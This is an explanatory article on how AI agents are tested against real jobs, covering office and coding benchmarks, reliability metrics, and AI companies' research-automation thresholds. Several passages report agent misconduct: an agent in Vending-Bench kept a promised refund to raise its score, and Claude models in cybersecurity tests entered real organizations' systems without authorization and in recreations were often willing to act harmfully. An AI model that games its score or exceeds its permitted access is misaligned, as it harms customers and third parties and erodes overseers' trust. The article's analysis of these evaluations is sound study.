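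Those last two faults would cause trouble in the clerk's job. If the warehouse says it will check the valve delivery tomorrow, she has to remember to ask again then. If she tells the finance manager that all 400 invoices match, he will release the payments.

In longer projects, the information is also more scattered. Artificial Analysis built the AA-Briefcase suite from multi-week projects where the agent must work through thousands of source files, such as emails, chat threads, meeting transcripts and data exports. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*, Claude Fable 5 met the highest share of criteria, but it met every criterion on only 3% of the 91 tasks. On 31 tasks, no model met even half of the criteria. Fable 5 is two versions behind Fable 5.2, which completed far more freelance projects, so the 3% may well be out of date.

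### Running a shop for months

In Vending-Bench, which the start-up Andon Labs released in 2025, an agent runs a vending machine for months of simulated time, rather than a single nine-hour day. The agent starts with $500, emails suppliers, sets prices, restocks the machine and pays a daily fee of $2. Its score is what the business is worth at the end.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged about $2,200, compared with $844 for the one person who tried. But even the best models failed in some runs, often after misreading a delivery date and acting as though the stock had already arrived. In one run Claude concluded that the business had closed, noticed that the daily fee was still being charged, and tried to report this to the FBI as a crime.

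Andon Labs later made the simulation a year long and added dishonest suppliers. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 finished with about $8,000 on average, while Andon Labs had estimated that a good strategy could earn around $63,000. The final balance also doesn't show how the agent behaved. For example, Opus 4.6 promised a customer a refund and then kept the money, which raised its score.

Anthropic tried the same idea with real money. In Project Vend, it let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month in 2025, while people from Andon Labs did the physical work. Claude found suppliers for unusual requests, but the shop lost money. Claude sold metal cubes for less than they cost, gave discounts to staff who asked for them, and did not take up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online.

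In December 2025 Anthropic reported on a second phase with newer models, better tools for tracking costs and customers, and a procedure that made the agent check prices before quoting them. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, because of the procedures as well as the models. Staff could still talk the agent into bad ideas, such as a contract to buy onions at a price fixed in advance, which US law prohibits.

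Both trials used models that are now several generations old, so their scores are weak evidence of how well current agents perform. The trials' design is still useful because the agent has to deal with the consequences of its own earlier decisions for weeks or months.

### Small samples of real work and large samples of simulated work

No single test covers a whole job, and each leaves out something different.

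| Test | Parts of a job it includes | Parts it leaves out | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch's Automation Reports | Real assignments, an employer's own standards, finding context | Feedback on drafts, competing duties, learning over weeks | 11 tasks |
| Ho's trial | Real websites, and comments from a colleague on the article | Most of his job | 3 tasks |
| TheAgentCompany | Company software, colleagues to ask | A shared history from one task to the next | 175 tasks |
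| ORGWorld | Changing priorities, company rules, work that depends on colleagues | Anything that takes longer than a day | 56 days |
| SWE-CoWork | Collecting requirements from people and records | Work other than software development | 101 assignments |
| Vending-Bench | Months of responsibility for one business | Real customers, a manager, a team | One business, many runs |
| Project Vend | Real customers and real money | Physical work, most kinds of office work | One small shop |

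Chance can distort results from a small sample of real work. If a model's scores on Epoch's tasks typically differed from its average by 20 percentage points, the margin of error on an average of 11 tasks would be about 12 points either way. One unlucky attempt could also change the order of the models. And because the tasks come from a single research group, even a perfect score would be weak evidence that a model could handle the wholesaler's invoices.

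More data can't make a simulation more realistic. Running ORGWorld on 5,600 days instead of 56 would cut the margin of error from 12 points to about one, but the simulated colleagues would be no more like real ones. Barres and colleagues note that these simulated colleagues follow scripts that the developers wrote. Scripts keep the test fair, because every agent meets the same people, but a scripted colleague can't misunderstand a question or hold a grudge unless the developers planned it.

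Other developers have language models play the coworkers and try to keep them consistent. Barres and colleagues compare controls for this, such as limits on what a simulated person can see and do. One benchmark, TeachArena, regenerates any reply that fails a check. These controls can keep a simulated warehouse manager from inventing a delivery, but only a comparison with real managers could show whether it behaves like them.

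Simulation lets testers repeat a day and change one thing. Xuan could find out how much missing information mattered only by rerunning the same assignments with complete requirements. Epoch can't easily do that with a real project, since staff would have to grade every new attempt by hand.

The wholesaler could combine the two approaches by using simulated days to rule out weak agents and then running the best one beside the clerk for three months. The agent would get a copy of each day's real documents but would not be able to send emails or pay anyone. The wholesaler could then compare what the agent would have done with what the clerk did. This would cover hundreds of real invoices, including odd ones that no test designer would think of. It wouldn't show how the valve supplier would have responded to the agent's emails.

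### When an employer grades its own staff

Comparing agents with staff is fair only if the employer grades both by the same standard, and an employer that tests agents on its own work may find this difficult. A manager who has worked with a clerk for years will overlook a late posting because she knows the clerk will correct it on Monday, but she may go through the agent's file line by line for mistakes.

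A rubric can also be too lenient on the agent. If everyone in the accounts department has the same bad habit, such as approving small invoices without looking for a delivery note, nobody will think to include that check in the rubric, and an agent that copies the habit will pass.

Epoch AI's *Kelly Hong* describes Epoch's tasks as "manually graded by our own standards". Using its own standards is the test's strength, since only Epoch knows what it would publish, but it also exposes the test to both kinds of bias. Epoch AI's job advertisement *Researcher, Evaluations* assigns one person to choose the tasks, write the rubrics and assess the models. That person could unintentionally write a rubric around the faults they expect to find in an agent's work.

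The problem is worse when workers judge their own replacement. They know the work better than any outside grader, but they also have the most to lose if the agent does well. Ho chose his tasks, instructed the agents and decided whether he would use the results. In Platformer's *How much of my boss's job can AI do?*, a journalist describes building an agent to take assignments from an editor and write the journalist's usual part of a newsletter. It went "pretty well", but not well enough for the journalist to lose the job.

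Grading without names removes part of the bias. The finance manager could receive 12 monthly files in the same format and in random order, six from the agent and six from the clerk, and decide which ones she would accept. If she rejects four of the agent's files and three of the clerk's, the difference is too small to count against the agent, and the wholesaler also learns that half of the clerk's files fall short of her standard. This would be harder at Epoch, because staff would probably recognize a colleague's chart.

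## How much checking does an agent's work need, and what does it cost?

A finance manager who would accept half of an agent's files still has to check all of them to find the acceptable ones. The company's savings therefore depend on how long the agent's work takes to check and repair, as well as how often it is right. The best evidence comes from software, where programmers routinely review each other's code before using it, and researchers can compare these reviews with an automatic grader's results.

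### Code that passes its tests

METR's *Research Update* (2025) compares grading by automated tests with human review on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. One task was to write a function that cuts a section out of a text without splitting an emoji. The projects' own programmers took an average of 1.3 hours per task. METR gave the tasks to Claude 3.7 Sonnet in a basic scaffold and graded its work with the programmers' tests, which the agent couldn't see. The agent passed 38% of the time. METR's staff then read 15 of its patches (proposed changes to the code) in full, and none was good enough to add to the project without further changes.

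Four of those 15 patches had passed the tests. One of the four still had an error in its main function, three had missing or poor documentation, and all four lacked adequate tests of their own. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to finish a patch that had passed, and 42 minutes on average across all 15. These are rough guesses by people who hadn't written the original code. If they are about right, the agent had done nearly half the work without delivering anything usable. Both projects have strict standards, and a start-up building a prototype might have accepted some of the patches.

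For a larger study, METR (2026) recruited four maintainers (the programmers who decide what goes into a project) from three projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 patches by five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR didn't tell them who had written each patch.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted. They approved only 68% of these, so METR treats 68% as a perfect score. If the maintainers approve 34% of a model's patches, the model scores 34/68, or 50%. With this adjustment, the models scored about 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with SWE-bench's tests. METR concluded from this that maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests.

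Some of the rejected patches only ignored the project's conventions, but others broke another part of the software or didn't fix the bug. METR used the same data to calculate a 50% time horizon for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was about 50 minutes based on the tests and eight minutes based on the maintainers' decisions. Both figures are rough because few of the tasks are long, but METR considers the large gap between them a solid finding.

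METR made the review easier for the agents by asking the maintainers to overlook missing tests. But each agent had only one attempt, whereas a programmer would normally get comments and try again. METR thinks better instructions and feedback could fix many of the faults, and doesn't claim that agents are unable to meet the maintainers' standard.

### What newer models have changed

METR's list of notes up to mid-November 2026 includes no repeat of the study with newer models. The closest substitutes are benchmarks that grade patches on the problems a maintainer would object to. For FrontierCode, more than 20 maintainers wrote tasks from their own projects and spent over 40 hours on each task. According to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, the grading covers style, the quality of the agent's own tests, and whether the patch changes only what it should. A patch that fails a blocking requirement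 scores zero.

Claude Opus 5.5 leads on the harder second version with a score of 45.5%, which is a weighted total of the requirements it met, not the share of patches that maintainers would accept. Cognition also reports that models still struggle to work out what the user wants and to respect unstated limits.

*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) tested seven models on 100 change requests from 87 projects, with five runs per task. The grader gives partial credit, but it also includes requirements a patch must meet for a maintainer to accept it. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%. The typical reference solution changes 471 lines of code, compared with about 17 in METR's sample from SWE-bench Verified, so newer models are attempting much larger jobs. They still can't do them dependably, since on 80 of the 100 tasks no model earned full credit in all five runs. Pigott selected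 tasks that are hard for current models, which would presumably do better on ordinary requests.

Real projects accept many agent-written patches. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, a July 2026 study, estimates the probability of acceptance at 84.3% for Claude, 73.5% for OpenAI's Codex and 43% for Cognition's Devin. These rates are not directly comparable with METR's, because the person who asked for a patch may have corrected it, or had the agent correct it, before submitting it.

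Acceptance doesn't guarantee that a patch is sound, either. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) followed 6,774 accepted agent patches and found that the odds of a later fix were 1.62 times as high as for people's patches in the same projects. If 10% of the people's patches needed a fix, about 15% of the agents' would. The agent that wrote the original patch also wrote 69.6% of the fixes, so people didn't have to write most of them. At the time of acceptance, the patches that later needed a fix looked almost the same as the others, so a reviewer would have had little basis for choosing which ones to check more closely.

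### Reliability

A reliable agent needs less checking. Rabanser and colleagues take their idea of reliability from aviation, nuclear power and other industries where failures are dangerous. They tested models up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on 26 airline tasks from τ-bench and 165 tasks from GAIA, which require browsing the web and working with files.

Each task was run five times to measure consistency, which pass^k also captures. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models have more ways to approach a task.

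*Robustness* is the share of an agent's accuracy that survives a small change in its working conditions:

robustness = accuracy after the change / accuracy before the change

The researchers count any result above 1 as 1. They made tools fail at random, changed the format of data such as dates, and reworded the instructions. Most agents coped well with the faulty tools and new formats, but many did worse with reworded instructions. The latest models were modestly better at this. At the wholesaler, the finance manager won't phrase her request the same way every month, so a test with one fixed instruction could overestimate how well the agent would do.

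Rabanser and colleagues also asked the agents after each task how confident they were. An agent is well *calibrated* if it is right 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. It has good *discrimination* if it reports more confidence in its successes than in its failures. Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination has generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA.

The clerk would save time if the agent's confidence scores discriminated between correct and incorrect invoices. Suppose an agent reports 95% confidence in each of 400 invoices and gets 20 of them wrong. It is perfectly calibrated, but she has to check all 400 to find the errors. If it marked 60 invoices as doubtful and all 20 errors were among them, she would have to check only those 60.

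The harm an agent does when it fails matters as well. Rabanser and colleagues had an AI model look for broken rules in each run and rate their severity from 0.25 to 1. They then calculated:

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations)

Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score and treat it as a separate requirement, since an average can hide a rare disaster. For example, an agent that makes a trivial mistake (severity 0.25) in 4% of its tasks scores 0.99, the same as an agent that wipes the ledger (severity 1) in 1% of its tasks. Recent models broke fewer rules on the airline tasks, where the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund.

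Even the strongest models are inconsistent on easy questions. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity’s First Exam*, gave 18 models 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right on every repeat and every variant in a family. With several tries allowed, the same five models reached 100%, so they could answer the questions but didn't always do so.

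The exam probably overstates how often models fail on everyday questions, because Kelly and colleagues built it from questions that at least one of five models had got wrong. It also consists of single questions, with no tools or long tasks. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less there than on text. That result is still directly relevant to office work, where an agent that misreads a quantity on a scanned delivery note may not correct the mistake by reasoning for longer.

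### Failures too rare for a test to find

If the agent handles 100 test invoices without paying the wrong supplier, its true rate of wrong payments could still be nearly 3%. At a true rate of p, the chance of 100 trials without a wrong payment is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰, which is about 5% when p is 3%. More generally, n trials without a failure rule out only rates above about 3/n, with 95% confidence.

| Trials without a failure | Highest rate still plausible | What that rate would mean at 400 invoices a month |
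|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 12 wrong payments a month |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | About one a month |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | About one every eight months |

The rule assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the real work. Many test suites have only a few hundred tasks, and repeating a task adds less information than running a new one. Running 50 tasks 20 times each produces 1,000 trials but covers only 50 situations.

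Aviation has the same problem. The US regulator's target, which Rabanser and colleagues cite, is at most one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Showing this by flying alone would take about three billion hours without such an error, so engineers also analyze how each system could fail.

In 2026, several AI models entered real outside systems during security tests, and pre-release tests had given no warning. OpenAI disclosed one case in July. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to three organizations' systems in six of those runs. The instructions described the exercises as simulations without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, then searched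 about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, so a test suite of ordinary size would almost certainly have missed the problem. But when Anthropic recreated one of the situations in a simulation, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models about 30% of the time. Anthropic had never tested its models on an exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within its permitted scope. Testers could have found the problem much sooner by building such situations than by adding ordinary trials.

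The models in these tests were told to attack a target and ran without the safeguards of the released products. Anthropic considers the behavior unlikely in ordinary use. An accounting agent would face different unusual situations, such as a supplier changing its bank details while the finance manager is away.

No affordable test can rule out every rare failure, so the employer also has to limit the damage a failure can do. For example, if the agent can prepare payments but only the finance manager can release them, she has a chance to stop a wrong payment. The employer then has to pay for the time she spends checking.

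### When delegating saves money

Suppose a reconciliation takes an accountant two hours at $75 an hour, or $150. An agent can attempt it for $20, and the accountant needs half an hour, or $37.50, to check the result. If it is wrong, she does the whole task herself. Delegating saves money on average if:

agent cost + checking cost + (1 − success rate) × redoing cost < human cost

If the agent succeeds 60% of the time, the average cost is $20 + $37.50 + 0.4 × $150 = $117.50, so the wholesaler saves $32.50 per task. If it succeeds 30% of the time, the cost is $20 + $37.50 + 0.7 × $150 = $162.50, and the wholesaler would do better to give the task straight to the accountant. The break-even success rate is $57.50 / $150, or about 38%.

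An agent can therefore be worth using even if it fails often, provided its work is quick to check. But if the check took an hour and three quarters, the agent and the check would together cost $151.25, and even a perfect agent would lose money. This can easily happen with work such as invoice matching, where the only way to check a match may be to redo the matching.

The rule is too pessimistic if the accountant can repair a failed attempt instead of starting again. In METR's 2025 estimates, repairing a patch took 42 minutes, about 54% of the 78 minutes it took to write one. At that ratio, a repair would cost about $81, and the agent with the 30% success rate would cost about $114 per task. Even an agent that failed every time would cost $138.50 per task, which is less than the accountant would cost.

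The rule is too optimistic in assuming that the check catches every failure. Suppose it misses one failure in ten, and each missed failure costs the wholesaler $2,000, perhaps because it pays a bill twice and can't recover the money. With the agent that succeeds 60% of the time, the average cost becomes:

$20 + $37.50 + 0.4 × (0.9 × $150 + 0.1 × $2,000) = $191.50

That is more than the accountant's $150, but she makes mistakes too. If 5% of her reconciliations contain an uncaught error that costs $2,000, her true cost is $250 per task, and the agent is cheaper again. An employer who counts the agent's errors but not the accountant's can easily make the wrong choice.

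If the agent were much better, the wholesaler might consider dropping the check. At the same prices, the check costs more than it saves once the agent fails less than about 2.3% of the time. But an agent that completes 100 trials without a failure could still have a failure rate of nearly 3%, so that result would not be enough to justify dropping the check. The 2.3% threshold also depends on the $2,000 figure, which could be far too low for a failure that nobody has seen yet.

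### The developers who were slower with AI

The cost rule leaves out some of the time spent using an agent, such as writing instructions and waiting for results. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) describes a randomized trial by METR that timed whole tasks, with and without AI. The trial used real tasks from the developers' own projects and the AI models of February to June 2025. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), 16 developers completed 246 tasks.

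The developers listed the tasks they planned to do, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). This surprised METR, since the best models of the time could complete 40–52% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The 15 reviewed patches were for projects in this trial, so unusable patches probably didn't save these developers time, although the repair times suggest they did.

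METR thinks the gap between passing tests and satisfying maintainers makes the slowdown slightly less surprising. The developers also knew their projects well, so they had less time to save than a newcomer would. The result is therefore weak evidence about less experienced developers or unfamiliar code, and no evidence about the models of late 2026.

In August 2025, METR began a second trial, using newer tools, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported the results in February, after more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took the returning developers 18% less time, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. They took the new developers 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Neither result rules out that AI made no difference.

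METR considers these estimates unreliable, mainly because the people and tasks that AI helps most were missing. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One said he avoided tasks that would take him 20 hours but that AI could finish in two. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made more people unwilling to join.

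Suppose AI halves the time for half of a developer's tasks and makes no difference to the rest. If all the tasks take equally long without AI, it saves 25% of the developer's time. But if the developer submits only tasks where AI makes no difference, the trial will show no saving.

Running agents in parallel also made time hard to measure, because a developer who starts an agent on one task and works on another while waiting can't easily report how long either took. Some developers also said the quality of their work differed with and without AI, so work finished faster wasn't always of equal quality.

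METR believes AI probably sped up developers more in early 2026 than in early 2025, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), a reanalysis, estimates a 20% speed-up using assumptions chosen to favor a high figure, compared with about 6% in METR's data as a whole. The effect could be even larger for the keenest AI users, who were the least likely to take part.

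A trial that times only the person using AI can also miss extra work for colleagues. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a research review, cites data that the company Faros AI collected from 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026, individual developers were still getting more done with AI, but code review time, bugs per developer and incidents per patch had all grown several times faster than their output. This wasn't an experiment, so other changes at the companies may explain part of the growth.

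The wholesaler could run a better trial than METR's in one respect. It can decide which invoices to include, so the clerk couldn't hold back those she would rather give to the agent. Each month it could divide its suppliers at random into two groups. The clerk would handle invoices from one group alone and from the other with the agent. For each group, the wholesaler would add up her hours and the hours the finance manager spent checking, and count the errors that suppliers reported later.

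## How do AI companies judge whether a model could replace their researchers?

If a model could do the work of an AI company's own researchers, the company could run thousands of copies of it. The copies might soon produce a better model, which could speed up the next round of research. Researchers call this loop *recursive self-improvement*. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a pilot study, cites economic models in which the loop compresses many years of progress into months. Governments and outside testers would then have far less time to react to each new model. Safety policies therefore set levels of research ability at which a company must strengthen its protections, and the company has to judge whether its newest model has reached them.

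### From replacing a researcher to doubling the pace

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 set one threshold at a model that could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". A second threshold was based on the pace of progress. Anthropic estimated that the *effective compute* behind the best models, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips, had grown about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. A model would cross the second threshold if it led to two years of such growth in one year, or roughly a thousandfold increase (35 × 35).

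Anthropic at first set a single threshold that a model could reach by meeting either condition. It split the conditions into two separate levels in March 2025 and rewrote the policy in February 2026. In April 2025, OpenAI replaced the original "model autonomy" category in its Preparedness Framework with "AI self-improvement", which has two levels.

| Policy | Threshold | What it is about |
|---|---|---|
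| Anthropic, 2024–25, lower level | The model can do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher | Filling a post |
| Anthropic, 2024–25, higher level | One year of progress equals two average years from 2018–2024 | Pace |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | The model can fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large, top-tier research teams | Either |
| OpenAI, "High" | The model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Productivity of the people who stay |
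| OpenAI, "Critical" | A superhuman research agent exists, or a new generation of models takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running | Either |

A model could reach OpenAI's "High" level without replacing anybody. Anthropic has also shifted from asking whether a model could replace a junior researcher towards asking how much AI speeds up research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic wrote in its August 2026 public risk report that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

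### When a test can no longer rule a model out

A low score can rule out a capability. In 2025 OpenAI collected 20 problems that had each delayed one of its major projects by at least a day, and GPT-5 solved almost none of them. If the testers made a fair effort to get the model's best performance, that result is good evidence that GPT-5 couldn't replace the staff who had solved those problems. But a model that solved all 20 might still be unable to do the job, because somebody had already noticed and described each problem.

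A company that relies on these tests can therefore defend the statement "our model is not there yet" only while its models fail. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated most of Anthropic's automatic tests of AI research, so they no longer helped to rule the threshold out. Anthropic came to rely more on asking its own staff. Its system cards report these answers:

| Model | Staff asked | Could it replace an entry-level researcher? | Self-reported productivity gain |
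|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 18 | None thought so | Median 100%, mean 220% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 16 | None thought so, even with three months of work on the scaffold | Median 100%, mean 152% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 18 | One thought it already could; four gave it even odds within three months | About fourfold output, on average |

The zero for Opus 4.6 came after Anthropic questioned some respondents a second time. Five of the 16 had first answered that the model could already do the job or probably could with a better scaffold. Anthropic contacted them because some of their other answers seemed inconsistent with this. It reported that they had been thinking of an easier standard or became more pessimistic on reflection. Anthropic may well have been right about each of them, but a company that rechecks only the answers that would trigger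 its threshold will tend to end up with fewer such answers. It didn't recheck the answers for Mythos Preview, and said it suspected the numbers would have fallen if it had.

Samples of 16 or 18 employees are also small. Suppose one employee in ten has found a way to make the model do a junior researcher's job. A random sample of 18 would miss all of them about 15% of the time (0.9¹⁸). A majority vote is also the wrong way to decide whether the model can do the job, because one employee who could demonstrate an agent doing it would outweigh 17 who had never managed it.

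The productivity figures have a different weakness, which is that people are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up. Developers in METR's 2025 trial thought AI had made them about 20% faster, when it had slowed them down. Even an accurate figure would measure how much an employee gets done with the model's help, not what the model could do in the employee's place. Anthropic similarly argued that a fourfold gain in individual output with Mythos Preview was far too little to double the pace of research.

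In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR thought the staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk because of its sample size and the coarseness and framing of its questions. METR also objected that the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before fully automating it. Much of the remaining evidence came from internal test suites and monitoring, and the public could read only summaries of the results.

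### Who decides, and what they gain

An AI company has an incentive to find that its model is below a safety threshold, because crossing it brings extra work, delays and attention from regulators. The employees it surveys also have a stake in the result, since many own shares and all are judging whether a product could take over work like theirs.

Anthropic's August report is the clearest documented case of a gap between public and private statements. According to Brinsa, the central estimate in the private version was just below a factor of two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR, which read the private version, calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. The public sentence was consistent with the central estimate, but readers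 could not tell from it how close the estimate was to two.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models as of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

METR had unusually good access to Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time people worked there for eleven weeks. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free.

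To measure the pace of progress, METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into a single scale. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had been improving on this scale 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. This difference arises either because Anthropic's earlier models were better than their scores suggested, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

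METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Taken literally, that is about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, with the rest due to other changes, such as more staff or computing power.

Outsiders can't check most of the evidence behind these judgments. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and that it removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other AI developers. That concern is legitimate, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgment instead of Anthropic's. This is still an improvement, because METR had less to gain from a particular answer and was free to publish any disagreement.

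### OpenAI's automated research intern

A company has a reason to set the bar high for a safety threshold, but it would gain from setting the bar low for an achievement it wants to announce. In the autumn of 2025 OpenAI set a goal of building an "automated research intern" by September 2026, and on September 6 it announced that it had succeeded. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines the intern as a system that can carry out "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Gear Live (2026) points out that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and graded the result.

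The definition covers the tasks an agent can complete but sets no success rate, so an agent that completes one three-day task in ten would meet it. It also allows people to keep directing the work. OpenAI disclosed that, over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. People also set the priorities, judged which ideas to pursue, and decided when to train or release a model.

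Much of the supporting evidence was about how much OpenAI's researchers used agents. By mid-August, agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked. *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) warns against reading this as research going three times faster, since the total includes failed work. Researchers were running more experiments than ever, but OpenAI's computing power had also grown significantly.

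One piece of evidence does resemble replacement, because agents apparently took over a service that people used to provide. Several of OpenAI's technical teams used to hold office hours where researchers could get help with broken experiments. Attendance fell in 2026 as researchers took these problems to agents, and one team stopped holding the sessions and moved on to other work.

In November OpenAI published figures on how often agents succeed without help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main results:

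| Research tasks given to agents | Estimated success without human help |
|---|---|
| Two to four hours of human work, March | 23% |
| Two to four hours, October | 46% |
| Four to eight hours, March | 13% |
| Four to eight hours, October | 35% |
| Monitoring training runs for problems, August to October | 79% |
| Writing the code that serves models to users, August to October | 25% |

These success rates are better evidence than running time, because they come from work that researchers wanted done. They are also much lower than a time horizon of about a week would suggest. But OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed what they delegate. For example, if agents succeeded at 40% of the easier tasks and 6% of the harder ones in March, and researchers delegated equal numbers of each, the average would be 23%. If researchers then stopped delegating the harder tasks, the success rate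 would rise to 40% without any improvement in the agents. The success rate could also understate any improvement, because people who trust an agent more may give it harder work.

The agents finished 46% of the two-to-four-hour tasks without help, but OpenAI has not published the same figures for people. A new intern working alone might also finish fewer than half of the tasks that take an experienced researcher four hours, so the result is weak evidence that the agents are worse than interns. It is better evidence that they cannot handle a researcher's workload alone, since the other tasks needed a person's help or went unfinished.

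The separate success rates for the two job types in the table are more useful for judging replacement than their average. An agent that succeeds at 79% of monitoring tasks could do most of the overnight monitoring of a training run, if it reliably wakes someone to handle the rest. The same agents succeed less often at writing serving code, so someone who does that work can delegate far less to them. An average for "research" would mislead a manager about either job.

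OpenAI also asked 101 people what they would give up to keep their agents. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or 30% of its computing power. If six people with agents would do as well as ten without, each of the six is getting about 1.7 times as much done (10 / 6). The question was hypothetical, and the answer assumes that six people stay to direct the agents, so it doesn't show that agents could run the team alone.

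*OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (The Rundown AI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers, in interviews, criticized the agents' judgment and complained of "AI slop". They said people had come up with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they were asked about. But they reported that Codex had helped generate key insights for training GPT-6 Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, and one researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their edge in ideas.

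Anthropic publishes a measure that comes closer to counting replaced work. The company estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, with each task weighted by the time it would take a person. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad request, under supervision. In one example, Claude found and repaired a fault in a data pipeline, tested the repair, and asked an engineer whether to put it into use. Claude also supplied some of the ratings behind the 26%, so the figure would be inflated if Claude overrated its own work.

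### Choosing experiments better than experts

An agent that can write code still can't replace a researcher if it doesn't know which experiments to run. Researchers call the ability to choose experiments well *research taste*. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested part of this ability by separating the choice of experiments from the programming. The model under test described experiments in words, and a second agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, wrote the code, ran it and reported the results. Human experts worked with the same coding agent, so neither side had an advantage in programming.

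The suite has eight tasks, such as selecting training data or training a small language model. Each attempt allows 40 hours of computing on one H100, a powerful AI chip, within 120 hours of real time. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford, and paid each to read up on the subject for 4 to 16 hours before starting. At least two experts attempted each task, without AI help in choosing or interpreting experiments, and the best attempt became the standard for that task.

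The score is a *compute multiplier*:

compute multiplier = computing time the expert needs to reach a result / computing time the model needs to reach the same result

If the expert needs 40 hours to reach a result and the model reaches it in 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, so on average it would need about 17 hours to match what the best expert did in 40. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, mainly because there are only eight tasks and the results differ greatly between them. Opus 5.5 refused one of the eight tasks, but its lead over the experts was almost the same when Jaffe and Sherburn compared everyone on the other seven.

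This is strong evidence about a skill that many people had expected AI to take longer to acquire. The agent beat the best of several well-qualified experts, and its attempts cost an average of $282 each, compared with $9,123 for an expert's. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

The same study also found that the quality of the models' final results, regardless of how much computing they used, has doubled only every 14.6 months and shows no acceleration. An employer who wants the best possible model at the end of a project may care more about this figure than about how quickly the agent reached the expert's level.

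The tasks also give the researcher a fast and accurate score after each experiment, which real research often lacks. Jaffe and Sherburn hid the score on four of the tasks, so the models had to invent their own measure of progress. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, the drop isn't statistically significant, and the experts always had a score, so they might also have done worse without one.

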